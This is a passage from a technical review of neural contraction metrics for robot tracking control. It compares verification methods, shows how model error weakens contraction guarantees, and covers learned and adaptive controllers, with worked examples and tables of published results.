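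The law also relies on condition C2 holding exactly. That is easy to arrange when B is constant, as it is for the quadrotor, but generally hard when B varies with the state. One workaround is to treat the original inputs as extra state variables and command their rates of change, but with four inputs this would multiply the number of corners by 16.

### Verified metrics in discrete time

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, study systems of the form x_{k+1} = f(x_k). They wanted to verify controllers whose networks use ReLU activations, which have kinks that leave the closed loop without a Jacobian at some states, so their condition compares two nearby states directly. For every state x and every small offset δ, the distance between f(x) and f(x + δ), measured with M(f(x)), must be at most ρ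 times the length of δ, measured with M(x), for a fixed ρ < 1. Summing this bound over small pieces of a curve extends the result to larger distances.

The condition is a single inequality between numbers, so it needs no matrix test. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier method by Fitzsimmons and Liu used a general-purpose logic solver to verify matrix inequalities by checking 2ⁿ − 1 determinants for each one. Li and colleagues instead use α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier that calculates linear bounds over a box and splits the box whenever the bounds are too loose.

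They verified four systems, each with two state variables. For the three systems without a neural controller, verification took between one and five minutes and covered 93% to 100% of the region where they had already proved convergence to the target. For the fourth, a pendulum with a neural controller, it took 5.8 hours and covered 89%. The verifier searches over both x and δ, so the search space has twice as many dimensions as the system has states. The pendulum result applies to a model that advances in steps of 0.05 seconds, so extending it to a continuously moving pendulum would require a bound on the discretization error.

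These experiments also show that a state-dependent metric can cover much more of the region than a constant one. The constant metric covered only 14% to 34% for the first three systems and gave no useful region for the pendulum. But in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis*, a constant diagonal matrix with entries 12 and 1 certified the same two-state polynomial benchmark as the learned metrics. The proof required checking only two matrices by hand, because the contraction matrix depends linearly on one coordinate. A constant metric is therefore worth trying before a more computationally demanding verification.

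### Staying inside the verified region

Even a complete proof of the inequality applies only while the robot, its reference and the moving curve between them all stay inside the verified region.

A box rarely guarantees this by itself. The two-state benchmark in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis* has the dynamics

ẋ₁ = −x₁,  ẋ₂ = x₁² − x₂,

and its verified box extends from −2 to 2 in both coordinates. At the corner (2, 2), x₂ increases at rate 2, so the state leaves through the top. A sufficient remedy is to find a convex set within the box that is forward invariant, meaning that no trajectory starting in it ever leaves.

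If the target is fixed, an energy or Lyapunov function can provide such a set. For a model of two connected generators, the paper uses an energy that never increases. A state that starts below a certain energy level therefore stays below it, and if that level set lies inside the box, the state never leaves the box. This set covers only about 40% of the smallest box tested. Before looking for a metric, Li and colleagues likewise verify that a Lyapunov function falls at every step inside one of its level sets and that the next state stays inside the box.

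When the reference moves, every state within some distance r of it must always lie in the verified region. If the overshoot factor is R, any robot that starts within r/R of its reference then stays within r of it, and so does the curve between them. For C3M's car, r is 0.1 and R may be as large as 10, so the initial error can be at most 0.01, which is 1 centimeter if the error is purely in position or about 0.6 degrees if it is purely in heading. The planner also has to keep the reference speed between 1.1 and 1.9 so that the car's speed stays within the verified range of 1 to 2.

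Disturbances use up the same margin. With R = 10 and λ = 0.1, the tube has a radius of 100ε, which must not exceed 0.1. The guarantee therefore allows a sideways slip of at most 1 millimeter per second. The actual controller probably tolerates much more than these limits, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### What conformal prediction certifies

Simulated robots often converge even where the proof does not apply, as in the C3M and quadrotor runs. Conformal prediction uses such runs to give a statistical guarantee about the next run, without using the contraction metric.

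The user first chooses a score for which high values are bad, such as the area under the error curve. The next step is to draw n runs at random, each with its own starting state and reference, and sort their scores. For an allowed failure probability α, take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks. It exceeds q only if its rank is above k, so

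P(new score > q) ≤ (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 100 runs and α = 0.05, k is 96, and the new score exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5/101, or just under 5%. In their proposition, Sun and colleagues give the bound as 1 − α, which would allow failure 95% of the time. Their definition of the threshold and the ranking argument they cite both give α.

C3M's score of 0.772 on the quadrotor is such a threshold, so a new simulated run with its start and reference drawn the same way has at least a 95% probability of scoring 0.772 or lower. The method works for any number of state variables and any controller. It needs at least 19 runs for α = 0.05 and 999 for α = 0.001.

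The guarantee has important limits:

- It is an average over the distribution, so a controller can fail on every sharp turn if sharp turns are rare enough. Over 1,000 flights, a 5% bound allows about 50 failures.
- The new run has to come from the same distribution. Sun and colleagues built their references from random combinations of sine waves, and a planner steering around obstacles may produce very different ones.
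- It covers only the chosen score over the simulated time. A small area under the error curve can hide a brief but large deviation, so a collision argument should use the largest error instead. For scores where low values are bad, such as a convergence rate, the threshold has to come from the other end of the list.
- The runs must be fresh. If the designer used them to choose between controllers, the new run no longer has the same standing as the old ones, and the ranking argument fails.

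(Conformal prediction can also bound the error of a learned model, which is a different use of the method.)

### Choosing a method

| Method | What a pass shows | Neural examples | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random samples | Violations fill a small fraction of the region | Any size | One evaluation per sample | Samples are independent and cover the region uniformly |
| Lipschitz grid | The inequality holds throughout the region | 2 states; the 4-state car with one estimated constant | 64 million points for 2 states | Every constant is a true upper bound |
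| Box bounds with corner checks | The inequality holds throughout the region | 10 states | 100 boxes with 1,024 corners each | For tracking, C2 holds exactly |
| Discrete-time verifier | Each step shrinks distances inside an invariant set | 2 states | 1 minute to 6 hours | The step model is exact |
| Conformal prediction | A new run exceeds the threshold with probability at most α | Any size | At least 1/α − 1 runs | The new run comes from the same distribution |

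For a robot with up to about ten state variables, training with box bounds in the loss is the most promising way to obtain a proof, if the metric can satisfy C2. The evidence for ten states comes from one quadrotor model, so other robots of that size may be harder. Adaptive boxes also suit small systems that already have a metric, but even three states can be difficult. In *Neurosymbolic Synthesis*, only 11 of 20 training runs on a three-state polynomial system produced a certificate, with a median of about 10,000 boxes. Allowing more boxes sometimes helps. On the generator model's middle-sized box, none of 20 learned metrics passed with a limit of 8,191 boxes, but two of them passed with a limit of 65,535.

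For larger systems, such as the 24-dimensional payload, conformal prediction is currently more practical than a proof, but it gives the engineer a failure probability for a stated set of missions instead of a convergence rate for every reference. The two methods work well together on smaller robots, where a proof can cover a small region around the reference and sampled runs can test the larger errors outside it.

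## Measuring what model error does to the guarantee

A proof that covers every state in a region is still only a proof about the model. The real robot may have more friction than the model assumes, or carry a heavier load, and a model fitted to data is least reliable where the data were thin. The model residual collects all of these errors in one function,

d(x, u) = ẋ − f(x) − B(x)u,

where ẋ is the robot's true rate of change. (Effects with memory, such as a motor that responds late, fit this definition only if the state includes the variables that carry the memory.)

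The residual affects the guarantee in three ways:

- Its size pushes the robot away from its reference, which widens the tube.
- Its derivative changes how fast neighboring trajectories approach each other, and can stop them from converging.
- Its value along the reference can make the reference infeasible, so that the real robot could not follow it even from a perfect start.

A residual can be tiny and still have a steep slope. Accurate predictions therefore don't settle whether the real robot contracts.

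### Size, and references the robot cannot follow

If ‖d‖ never exceeds ε, the residual can replace the disturbance in the earlier tube bound, which gives a radius of Rε/λ. This bound requires only that the model's closed loop contracts and that the residual stays within ε along the robot's actual path. For a car that moves 2% slower than its speed reading, the residual at 2 meters per second is 0.04 meters per second. With an overshoot R of 10 and a rate λ of 0.5, the tube then has a radius of 0.8 meters.

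The two-variable example shows how a reference becomes infeasible. Its model is

ẋ₁ = −x₁ − x₁³ + x₂²,  ẋ₂ = u,

and the controller from the earlier section has λ = 0.25 and R = 1. According to the model, the system can rest at (1, √2) with zero input, because −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. Suppose the true equation for x₁ contains an extra −0.1. At (1, √2), x₁ now falls at a rate of 0.1, and no input acts on x₁ directly, so the system cannot stay there. The controller still brings x₂ to √2, and x₁ settles at about 0.975. This offset is well within the tube's radius of 0.4, but it is permanent, and a higher gain on x₂ would not reduce it. Replanning would, because the true system can rest at x₁ = 1 with x₂ = √2.1. If the extra −0.1 were in the second equation instead, an input of 0.1 would cancel it and the reference states would remain feasible.

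*Learning Contraction Policies from Offline Data* (Rezazadeh, Kia and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar offset in a simulated double pendulum. The controller reached its target on the learned model, but under the true dynamics the arms came to rest slightly away from it. A simulation in *Universal Adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) supports replanning as the remedy. Two controllers used the same contraction metric on a system with three state variables and unknown parameters. The one that kept updating its reference with new parameter estimates tracked better than the one with a fixed reference.

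A claim that the tracking error goes to zero therefore requires a reference that the real robot can follow exactly. *Learning disturbance models for offset-free reference tracking* (2023) explicitly assumes this, and *Boosting the transient performance of reference tracking controllers with neural networks* (2025) considers only references that the undisturbed system can track perfectly. For other references, the realistic goal is a bounded error, which *Model Predictive Control with Infeasible Reference Trajectories* (2021) establishes through input-to-state stability.

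### How much slope error contraction can absorb

With the controller u = k(x, x*, u*) in place, the true closed loop is ẋ = g(x, t) + d(x, k). Its Jacobian is F + J, where F belongs to the model and

J = ∂d/∂x + (∂d/∂u)K, with K = ∂k/∂x.

The second term arises because a change in the state also changes the command, and the residual depends on the command.

Take a constant metric M first. The true loop contracts at a rate λ′ if

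(F + J)ᵀM + M(F + J) + 2λ′M ⪯ 0.

The terms with F contribute at most −2λM. To bound the terms with J, write a displacement as δx = M^(−1/2)y, so that its squared length under the metric is ‖y‖². Then

δxᵀ(JᵀM + MJ)δx = 2yᵀM^(1/2)JM^(−1/2)y ≤ 2√(m₂/m₁) ‖J‖ ‖y‖².

The square root is the overshoot R, so the inequality holds with

λ′ = λ − R‖J‖.

The system still contracts if R‖J‖ is less than λ everywhere in the region. With eigenvalues of M between 0.1 and 10 and λ = 0.5, ‖J‖ must be below 0.05 per second. If ‖J‖ is half that limit, the contraction rate is halved.

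This standard is hard for a learned model to meet. When a car drives at a speed of 2, the velocity component v cos θ changes by up to 2 per radian of heading. An error of 0.05 in that derivative, which is 2.5% of its maximum, uses up the whole margin even if every other derivative is exact.

The controller's gain makes the standard even stricter. If the true input matrix differs from B by a constant matrix of norm 0.01 and the gain K has norm 5, the term (∂d/∂u)K alone can reach 0.05. Rezazadeh and colleagues' discrete-time condition includes the same effect by multiplying the residual's Lipschitz constant by one plus the controller's. In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) likewise separate the part of the closed-loop Jacobian that comes through the controller, and limit the slope of the controller network to keep that part small.

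The norm test is sufficient but can be far too strict, because it ignores the direction of the error. Extra damping d = −0.2x has a Jacobian of norm 0.2, four times the limit, yet it raises the contraction rate from 0.5 to 0.7. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability* (2021) proves a sharper result that accounts for direction. The combined system contracts at rate λ − μ whenever μ < λ, where μ is the fastest rate at which the residual alone can drive two states apart, measured in the same fixed norm as the model's contraction. A residual that pulls states together has a negative μ.

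Suppose the motor in the two-variable example delivers 1% less than commanded, so d = −0.01u in the second equation. At x₂ = 10 the controller's gain is about 150, which gives ‖J‖ ≈ 1.5, six times the limit of 0.25. But the high gain that amplifies the error also provides plenty of contraction in x₂. With the weaker motor included in the contraction inequality, the rate of 0.25 still holds at every state, and would hold even if the motor were 11% weaker. When the form of the error is known, checking the inequality directly is better than using the norm.

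### The extra term for a varying metric

A state-dependent metric adds a third term to the loss of rate. M now changes along the robot's true velocity, which includes d, so Ṁ contains an extra ∂_d M. If L_M is the Lipschitz constant of M, the rate becomes

λ′ = λ − R‖J‖ − L_M ε/(2m₁).

The new term depends on the size of the residual, so even a constant error, whose derivative is zero, can reduce the rate. If a metric's eigenvalues lie between 0.1 and 10 and the metric moves through most of that range within one unit of the state, its L_M is about 10. An error of 0.01 could then remove the entire rate of 0.5. *Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2020) proves a discrete-time counterpart, in which the loss is also proportional to the offset and to the metric's Lipschitz constant.

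The loss can be real and not just slack in the bound. *Global exponential stability (and contraction of an unforced system) does not imply entrainment to periodic inputs* (2023) examines the scalar system

ẋ = −x + (x/2) sin(x²),

which contracts in a state-dependent metric. Adding the constant 27/16 leaves the Jacobian unchanged, but contraction in that metric fails. The new system has equilibria at about 1.75, 2.67 and 2.90. States that start just below and just above 2.67 move apart and settle at the other two, so no metric could make this system contract everywhere.

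### A ripple that breaks contraction inside a valid tube

Return to the two-variable example, with the reference at rest at the origin and x₂ = 0. Let the true equation for x₁ be

ẋ₁ = −x₁ − x₁³ + 0.01 sin(200x₁).

The model is never wrong by more than 0.01, and its mean squared error over many ripples is 0.00005. But the slope of the residual reaches 0.01 × 200 = 2 per second, which is eight times the margin of 0.25. At the origin, adding the residual changes the slope from the model's −1 to +1, so nearby states move away from the origin.

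A state that starts at x₁ = +0.001 ends near +0.0095, and one that starts at −0.001 ends near −0.0095. Most of this motion happens within about five seconds. By then, the gap between the states should have shrunk from 0.002 to less than 0.0006 according to the contraction bound, but it has grown to almost 0.019. The system is no longer incrementally stable under this controller, so no other metric or proof can show that it is.

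The tube is unaffected. Its radius is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, and both states stay well inside it, so a planner that only needs to keep the robot clear of walls can still use it. But the contraction proof no longer guarantees that two runs from nearly the same start will end in the same place.

Errors of this kind are plausible. The magnets in many electric motors produce a small torque that rises and falls several times per turn, and an overfitted network can add ripples to its model of a robot with smooth dynamics. An error a sin(bx) has size a and maximum slope ab, so a limit on one gives no limit on the other.

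### When an error bound depends on itself

The tube in the ripple example holds because the bound of 0.01 applies at every state. A measured bound usually applies only where someone has tested the robot, and the tube may extend beyond that region.

Replace the ripple with d = 1.5x₁, and suppose the engineer has tested only states with |x₁| ≤ 0.1. The largest error there is 0.15, which gives a tube of radius 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. But the value 0.15 holds only up to |x₁| = 0.1, and the tube allows the state to go six times as far, to where the error could be 0.9. The bound is void. The true equation for x₁, with x₂ = 0, is now

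ẋ₁ = 0.5x₁ − x₁³,

so a state that starts at 0.01 leaves the tested region and ends near 0.707, outside even the supposed tube. Testing a larger region doesn't help. For a region of radius r, the error bound is 1.5r and the tube has a radius of 6r, so the tube is always larger than the region.

The reasoning is circular because the error bound holds only in the tested region, and the proof that the robot stays there relies on that bound. One way to avoid this is to consider the first moment at which the robot could leave the region. Until then the error bound holds, so the tube bound does too. If the tube and the effect of the initial error together fit strictly inside the region, the robot cannot reach its edge and so never leaves. If they don't fit, the argument doesn't establish that the robot stays inside. Zinage and colleagues instead assume that the closed loop never leaves the set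 covered in training, and say that their formal guarantee no longer holds if it does.

The same reasoning gives a formula for an error that grows with the distance from the reference. Suppose

‖d‖ ≤ ε₀ + s‖x − x*‖.

The ordinary distance is at most L/√m₁, where L is the distance under the metric, so

L̇ ≤ −(λ − Rs)L + √m₂ ε₀,

and the tube has a radius of Rε₀/(λ − Rs). It is finite only if the growth s is below λ/R, which is again 0.05 in the standard example. With ε₀ = 0.01, the radius is 0.2 for s = 0, 1 for s = 0.04 and 2 for s = 0.045. The assumed bound on d must hold throughout the larger tube.

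Tsukamoto and colleagues derive this formula for the error of a learned controller. The constant part of the error widens the tube, and the part that grows with distance reduces the rate. *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems* (2015) sets a similar limit on growth, the contraction rate divided by a condition number of the metric. Here s and ‖J‖ have the same limit but measure different things. The ripple has s = 0 because its size is bounded everywhere, but its ‖J‖ reaches 2.

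Feedback tightens the circle because a robot far from its reference also receives unusual commands. Chou, Ozay and Berenson, in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, include this effect. If the residual has Lipschitz constant L_d in state and input together, and the correction u − u* is at most δ times the tracking error, the effective rate is

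λ − L_d R(1 + δ).

With δ = 4, the standard example tolerates an L_d of only 0.01. Chou and colleagues point out that a large model error can make the effective rate negative. The tube then grows rapidly with time, so it is useful only for short plans.

### Why samples alone cannot bound a residual

The ripple 0.01 sin(200x₁) is zero at every multiple of π/200, or about 0.0157. An engineer who tested the robot only at those positions would find no model error, even if the ripple were a thousand times as high. Random positions would quickly reveal this particular ripple, but for any finite set of test points, some smooth function is zero at all of them and arbitrarily large in between.

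Bounding the residual between data points requires some assumption about smoothness, as does the grid check of the contraction inequality. Rezazadeh and colleagues assume a known upper limit L_d on the residual's Lipschitz constant. They bound the residual over a region by the largest error at any data point plus L_d times the greatest distance from any point of the region to its nearest data point.

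The distance term dominates when there are many variables. A car with four state variables and two inputs has six axes. If each axis covers a range of 2, L_d is 2, and the target for ε is 0.01, a regular grid needs about 10¹⁶ points, even if the model is perfect at all of them. 100,000 samples make a grid with about seven points per axis for the car, and fewer than three for a quadrotor with ten state variables and four inputs.

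The samples alone can't determine the constant L_d either. The steepest slope between any two samples is only a lower bound on L_d, and for the unlucky samples of the ripple that slope is zero. Rezazadeh and colleagues suggest estimating L_d by fitting a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the largest values of a bounded quantity. This replaces an assumption about the robot with one about the distribution of slopes. Chou and colleagues also use an estimate that is valid only with a stated probability and only near the training data.

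Physical knowledge can provide a firmer basis. If the only uncertainty is a payload between 0 and 2 kilograms, the equations of motion limit both the residual and its slope. A justified L_d also limits the Jacobian terms ∂d/∂x and ∂d/∂u, so the designer can use it in the contraction test as well as for the tube. (Other methods learn a statistical bound on the residual or cancel part of it while the robot runs.)

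### Errors in the input matrix

An error in B adds a residual proportional to the command. It also affects the search for a metric, because the method finds the unactuated directions from the model's B. If that B is wrong, the method checks the CCM conditions in the wrong directions.

Take the cart with ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u. Suppose an engineer estimates its velocity from logged positions by taking the difference over 0.2 seconds. Under a constant input, the cart's average velocity over that interval is x₂ + 0.1u. A model fitted to these estimates will therefore have

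B = (0.1, 1)ᵀ instead of (0, 1)ᵀ,

as if the motor could shift the position directly.

Now test the metric M = I at λ = 0.05. For the fitted model, the unactuated direction is (1, −0.1) and the left side of condition C1 is

−0.2 + 0.1 × 1.01 = −0.099,

which is negative, so the metric passes. For the real cart the direction is (1, 0) and the result is +0.1, so it fails. With M = I the overshoot is 1, and the false certificate promises that every error starts to shrink at once at a rate of at least 0.05. A real cart in the wrong place with the right velocity does not do this, because its position error at first stays constant. The controller built from this metric does stabilize the real cart, so a test drive would not reveal the mistake.

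Error in a learned B can also cause the test to miss an unactuated direction entirely. Cho and colleagues compute the unactuated directions with a singular value decomposition of the learned matrix, which gives n minus its rank directions. If an input has no effect at some state but the network outputs 0.001 there, the computed rank is too high and a direction that needs testing is left out. The resulting controller may rely on an input that does nothing. Treating singular values smaller than the model's likely error as zero would reduce this risk but make the test stricter.

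Data from a robot under feedback control make such errors more likely. If the commands always follow u = κ(x), the data determine only the sum f(x) + B(x)κ(x). Adding any matrix E(x) to B and subtracting E(x)κ(x) from f leaves the predictions on the data unchanged. Random variation in the commands removes this ambiguity, but only weakly if the variation is small. With noise of size 0.1 on a command, an error of 0.1 in an entry of B changes the prediction by only about 0.01.

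### An experiment on data coverage

Cho and colleagues tested how training data affect tracking on four simulated robots. For each robot they fitted f and B with neural networks on three datasets:

- The baseline set has 100,000 samples, with states and inputs drawn uniformly from their allowed ranges.
- The control-focused set pairs each state with three inputs instead of one, so it covers the inputs better and the states less well.
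- The real-world-focused set has only 10,000 samples, all from reference trajectories with some noise on the commands.

They then compared C3M with their own method, CARL. C3M trains its metric and controller on the learned model, while CARL trains the controller by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the metric. For both methods, they targeted λ = 0.5 and eigenvalues of M between 0.1 and 10, as in the standard example.

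The score is the total tracking error over a run, relative to the initial error and adjusted for run length. Lower is better, and the scale is different from the one in Sun and colleagues' earlier results. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals over five random seeds, each tested on 10 references with 10 starting states.

| Robot | Method | Baseline data | Control-focused | Real-world-focused |
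|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | C3M | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 1.06 ± 0.08 | 10.8 ± 1.8 |
| Car | CARL | 1.07 ± 0.05 | 1.05 ± 0.06 | 1.47 ± 0.11 |
| Planar drone | C3M | 29.6 ± 6.4 | 19.6 ± 11 | 33.2 ± 12.9 |
| Planar drone | CARL | 7.49 ± 0.84 | 7.12 ± 0.75 | 7.87 ± 1.14 |
| Neural lander | C3M | 2.63 ± 0.44 | 2.44 ± 0.39 | 3.88 ± 1.13 |
| Neural lander | CARL | 2.47 ± 0.42 | 2.33 ± 0.39 | 2.53 ± 0.83 |
| Quadrotor | C3M | 6.97 ± 1.72 | 5.68 ± 1.27 | 5.96 ± 1.63 |
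| Quadrotor | CARL | 5.55 ± 1.36 | 5.42 ± 1.21 | 5.75 ± 1.54 |

The car shows by far the clearest effect. With narrow, realistic data, C3M's error rose tenfold, from 1.06 to 10.8, while CARL's rose from 1.07 to 1.47. On the planar drone, C3M's error rose from 29.6 to 33.2, but the intervals overlap widely and C3M already did badly with the baseline data. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used no learned dynamics model, scored 12.7 there. On the quadrotor, C3M's mean error was lower with the narrow data than with the baseline, again with overlapping intervals. The neural lander falls in between, where C3M's error rose by almost half and CARL's changed little.

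The realistic dataset is ten times smaller as well as narrower, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of poor coverage from that of too little data. CARL also has more information than C3M, because it trains its controller in a simulator with the true dynamics and uses the learned model only to train the metric, while C3M uses the learned model for both. CARL's better scores therefore suggest that a good simulator protects a controller from errors in the model used to train the metric. They are weaker evidence of how CARL would perform if the simulator were wrong.

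Rezazadeh and colleagues' drone experiment is a more even comparison because every method used the same learned models. They fitted five models of different quality to one dataset and ran each controller from 256 starting states toward a fixed target. From the best model to the worst, prediction loss rose almost fivefold, and the contraction-based controller's tracking error rose from 1.91 to 3.57. When the same training was run without the contraction term, the error rose from 2.39 on the best model to 5.39 on the second-worst, and the worst model gave no usable controller. Model predictive control failed on the two worst models. Training for contraction seems to help a controller tolerate a poor model, at least on this task.

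None of these scores tests the certificate. Sun and colleagues' simulations showed that tracking can be good even where the contraction inequality fails. Poor tracking is also possible where the inequality holds on the learned model, so C3M's controller for the car may satisfy it there and still perform badly on the true dynamics. Cho and colleagues report neither the size nor the Jacobian of the residual, so it is unclear which effect caused the tenfold increase. In simulation, where the true equations are available, one can find out directly by putting the true f and B, with their derivatives, into the contraction inequality for the trained metric and controller and counting the states where it fails.

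## Keeping a guarantee when the dynamics are partly unknown

On a real robot, at least one of f and B is not fully known, so engineers can't evaluate the contraction inequality with the true dynamics, and any guarantee rests on an assumption about the unknown part. The methods below differ mainly in what they assume, and an assumption that is easy to accept usually leads to a weaker guarantee.

### Fitting a model that can be stabilized

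Ordinary regression picks the model that best predicts ẋ, whether or not any controller could make that model follow a reference. Singh, Sindhwani and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Stabilizable Dynamical Systems via Control Contraction Metrics*, make stabilizability part of the fit. Their data are triples (xᵢ, uᵢ, ẋᵢ) from observed trajectories. They search for f, B and a dual metric W that minimize

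Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) + B(xᵢ)uᵢ − ẋᵢ‖² + (w̄ − w̲) + penalties on the size of f, B and W,

subject to the CCM conditions and to w̲I ⪯ W ⪯ w̄I. The term w̄ − w̲ keeps the eigenvalues of W close together, which limits the overshoot R.

The CCM conditions multiply the model f by W, so learning both together is not a convex problem. Singh and colleagues therefore alternate between two convex problems, improving either the model or W while holding the other fixed. The conditions do not use measurements of ẋ, so the algorithm can also impose them at states where there are no data.

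If the robot is stabilizable and the search allows a rich enough set of metrics, the constraint removes only wrong models. This should help most when data are scarce and many models fit them equally well. In simulations of a planar drone with six state variables, Singh and colleagues found that plain regression could produce models whose trajectories were impossible to stabilize. The constrained models gave much better reference trajectories and tracking, especially with few demonstrations.

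The resulting certificate belongs to the fitted model, though, and may say nothing about the robot. Suppose the true equations are

ẋ₁ = 0.1x₁,  ẋ₂ = u.

Here x₁ grows whatever the controller does. If the fit adds a small false coupling, ẋ₁ = 0.1x₁ + 0.01x₂, the prediction is off by at most 0.01 for |x₂| up to 1, but the fitted model is a controllable linear system and so has a CCM for every rate λ. The constraint even pushes the fit toward such a coupling, because no metric exists without it. A large overshoot R is one clue that this has happened. With a constant W and λ = 0.5, the CCM condition requires W₁₂ < −60W₁₁. W can then be positive definite only if W₂₂ > 3,600W₁₁, so R is above 60.

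Singh and colleagues warn that a hard stabilizability constraint may worsen the model's fit if the robot isn't stabilizable everywhere, and they relax it into a form of regularization. The method is probably best used to learn a good model, with a separate argument to show that any guarantee for the model also holds for the robot.

### Staying where the model is accurate

Chou and colleagues make that connection by assuming that the residual d is smooth near the data. If eᵢ is the model error at data point i and L_d is the residual's Lipschitz constant, then

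‖d(x, u)‖ ≤ minᵢ { L_d ‖(x, u) − (xᵢ, uᵢ)‖ + eᵢ }.

The bound is small near the data and rises with distance from them. It applies inside a trusted domain, which consists of all states and inputs within a radius r of some data point. The method has four steps:

1. Fit the model with a loss that penalizes both the squared error and the steepest change in error between data points.
2. Train a metric for this model. If the model does not allow condition C2 to hold by construction, train a controller with it.
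3. Estimate L_d from fresh samples of the true dynamics. This means finding the steepest slope in each of many batches, fitting a Weibull distribution to those maxima, and taking its upper limit plus a margin for the uncertainty of the fit. The same procedure bounds the eigenvalues of M, the feedback gain and the worst value of the contraction inequality.
4. Plan with a randomly growing tree of trajectories. The planner computes a tube for each new branch and keeps the branch only if the tube misses every obstacle and the robot's states and commands cannot leave the trusted domain.

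The last step avoids the previous section's circular reasoning because the error bound now holds everywhere the robot can go within the tube.

The published constants show how much of the contraction rate the model error takes. For a simulated car, M's eigenvalues lie between 0.01 and 0.258, so R is 5.1. The nominal rate is 0.09 per second, L_d is 0.006, and the feedback correction is at most 1.01 times the tracking error. The effective rate is

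0.09 − 0.006 × 5.1 × (1 + 1.01) ≈ 0.029 per second,

about a third of the nominal one. If the model error along the plan is at most ε₀, the tube settles at a radius of about 177ε₀.

For a planar drone, R is 7.3, L_d is 0.007 and the correction is at most 1.96 times the error. The effective rate is about −0.06, so the tube keeps widening. Even with no further model error, its radius would double about every 11.5 seconds. The plans are still valid because the planner calculates the tube over the length of each plan.

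The third robot was a ten-link rope with 22 state variables, dragged by one end. The table shows in how many trials each robot left its tube, for the full method and three simpler versions.

| Robot | Trials | Full method | Average training error as the bound | Maximum training error as the bound | Full error bound, but free to leave the trusted domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 50 | 0 | 6 | 0, with no plan found in 19 | 43 |
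| Planar drone | 65 | 0 | 14 | No plan found in any trial | 65 |
| Rope | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 9 |

The last column is the most informative because that version used the same error bound but failed almost every time when plans could leave the trusted domain. There were no exits in 50, 65 and 10 trials, so the exit rates are below 5.8%, 4.5% and 26% respectively, each with 95% confidence. Because the rope's exit rate could still be as high as 26%, its result is encouraging but weak.

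Chou and colleagues estimate each constant so that the estimate is valid with probability 0.975, then multiply these probabilities to get the probability that all the estimates are valid. The car needs five constants, so the result is about 0.88. This is not a success rate per run, because if the estimate of L_d is too low, every later plan uses the same wrong value.

The method would also be hard to carry out on hardware, partly because the theory assumes noiseless training data. Estimating L_d also took 5,000 fresh samples for the car and 10,000 for each of the other robots, at random states and inputs near the data. These samples are easy to get from a simulator, but it would be hard to put a real drone in each of 10,000 chosen states.

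Another approach uses Gaussian processes, a regression method that attaches an uncertainty to every prediction. Smoothness is expressed through a kernel, a function that sets how closely the values at two states are related. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) uses a contraction metric to build a tube that contains the true trajectory with a probability the user chooses. However, *Probabilistically-Safe Bipedal Navigation over Uncertain Terrain via Conformal Prediction and Contraction Analysis* (2025) notes that such bounds can be too wide when data are limited, and that the kernel's assumptions may lead to underestimates of terrain error.

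### Which residuals a controller can cancel

A controller can also estimate the residual while the robot runs and subtract it. This works only for the part that acts through the inputs. Any residual splits into

d = BB⁺d + (I − BB⁺)d,

where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B. The first part is a combination of B's columns, so adding −B⁺d to the command removes it. Engineers call this part matched. The second part is orthogonal to every column of B, and no command can act on it directly.

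A propeller that delivers 10% less thrust than expected creates a matched residual, but a side wind on a planar drone creates an unmatched one, because the propellers can only turn the drone and push it along its own axis. The drone can lean into the wind, but then it no longer follows the tilt angle in its reference. The constant error in the first equation of the two-variable example poses the same difficulty, since no feedback on x₂ could remove it.

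A matched residual also leaves the metric valid. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (Lopez and Slotine, 2019) proves that a metric satisfying C1 and C2 for the model also satisfies them for the true system. The residual adds terms to the Jacobian, but those that come from changes in B cancel under C2. The remaining terms change the velocity only along input directions, so they do not affect C1. A residual with a steep slope can destroy contraction in general, but if it is matched, the metric stays valid. The controller may still need a higher feedback gain.

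### Adapting unknown constants

Lopez and Slotine assume that the residual is a set of known functions multiplied by unknown constants, such as a drag coefficient times speed squared. In the matched case the dynamics are

ẋ = f(x) + B(x)(u − φ(x)ᵀθ),

with φ known and θ unknown. The controller uses an estimate θ̂ and updates it continuously:

u = u_ccm + φᵀθ̂,  dθ̂/dt = −ΓφBᵀMγ_s.

Here u_ccm is the command from the ordinary CCM controller, γ_s is the geodesic's tangent at the robot's current state, and Γ sets the speed of adaptation. If a constant force acts on x₂ in the two-variable example and M = I, the update becomes dθ̂/dt = −Γ(x₂ − x₂*), which is the integral term of a standard PID controller.

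The convergence proof fits in a few lines. Let θ̃ = θ̂ − θ. The energy E of the geodesic satisfies

dE/dt ≤ −2λE + 2γ_sᵀMBφᵀθ̃.

The update rule makes θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃ change at exactly minus the last term, so

d/dt (E + θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃) ≤ −2λE.

The sum never increases, which limits the tracking error at all times, and under mild boundedness conditions E goes to zero. (The proof printed in the 2019 paper multiplies the update rule by an extra factor, but the argument here reaches the same conclusion without it.)

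The guarantee no longer covers the convergence rate. In the two-variable example, the feedback gain on x₂ is 0.5 near the origin. With Γ = 0.01, part of the error there decays at only 0.02 per second, although the metric's certified rate is 0.25. A larger Γ speeds up this decay but makes the controller more sensitive to noise and delay. The estimates also may not converge to the true constants. If the constants have known limits, Lopez and Slotine add a feedback term that makes the error shrink exponentially, but only down to a tube whose size depends on how wide the limits are.

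The method also extends to residuals one integration away from the input, as can happen when a motor has dynamics of its own. The metric must then depend on the parameter estimate θ̂, so it changes whenever θ̂ does. The input can cancel the effect of that change in this special case, but this is not guaranteed for residuals farther from the input.

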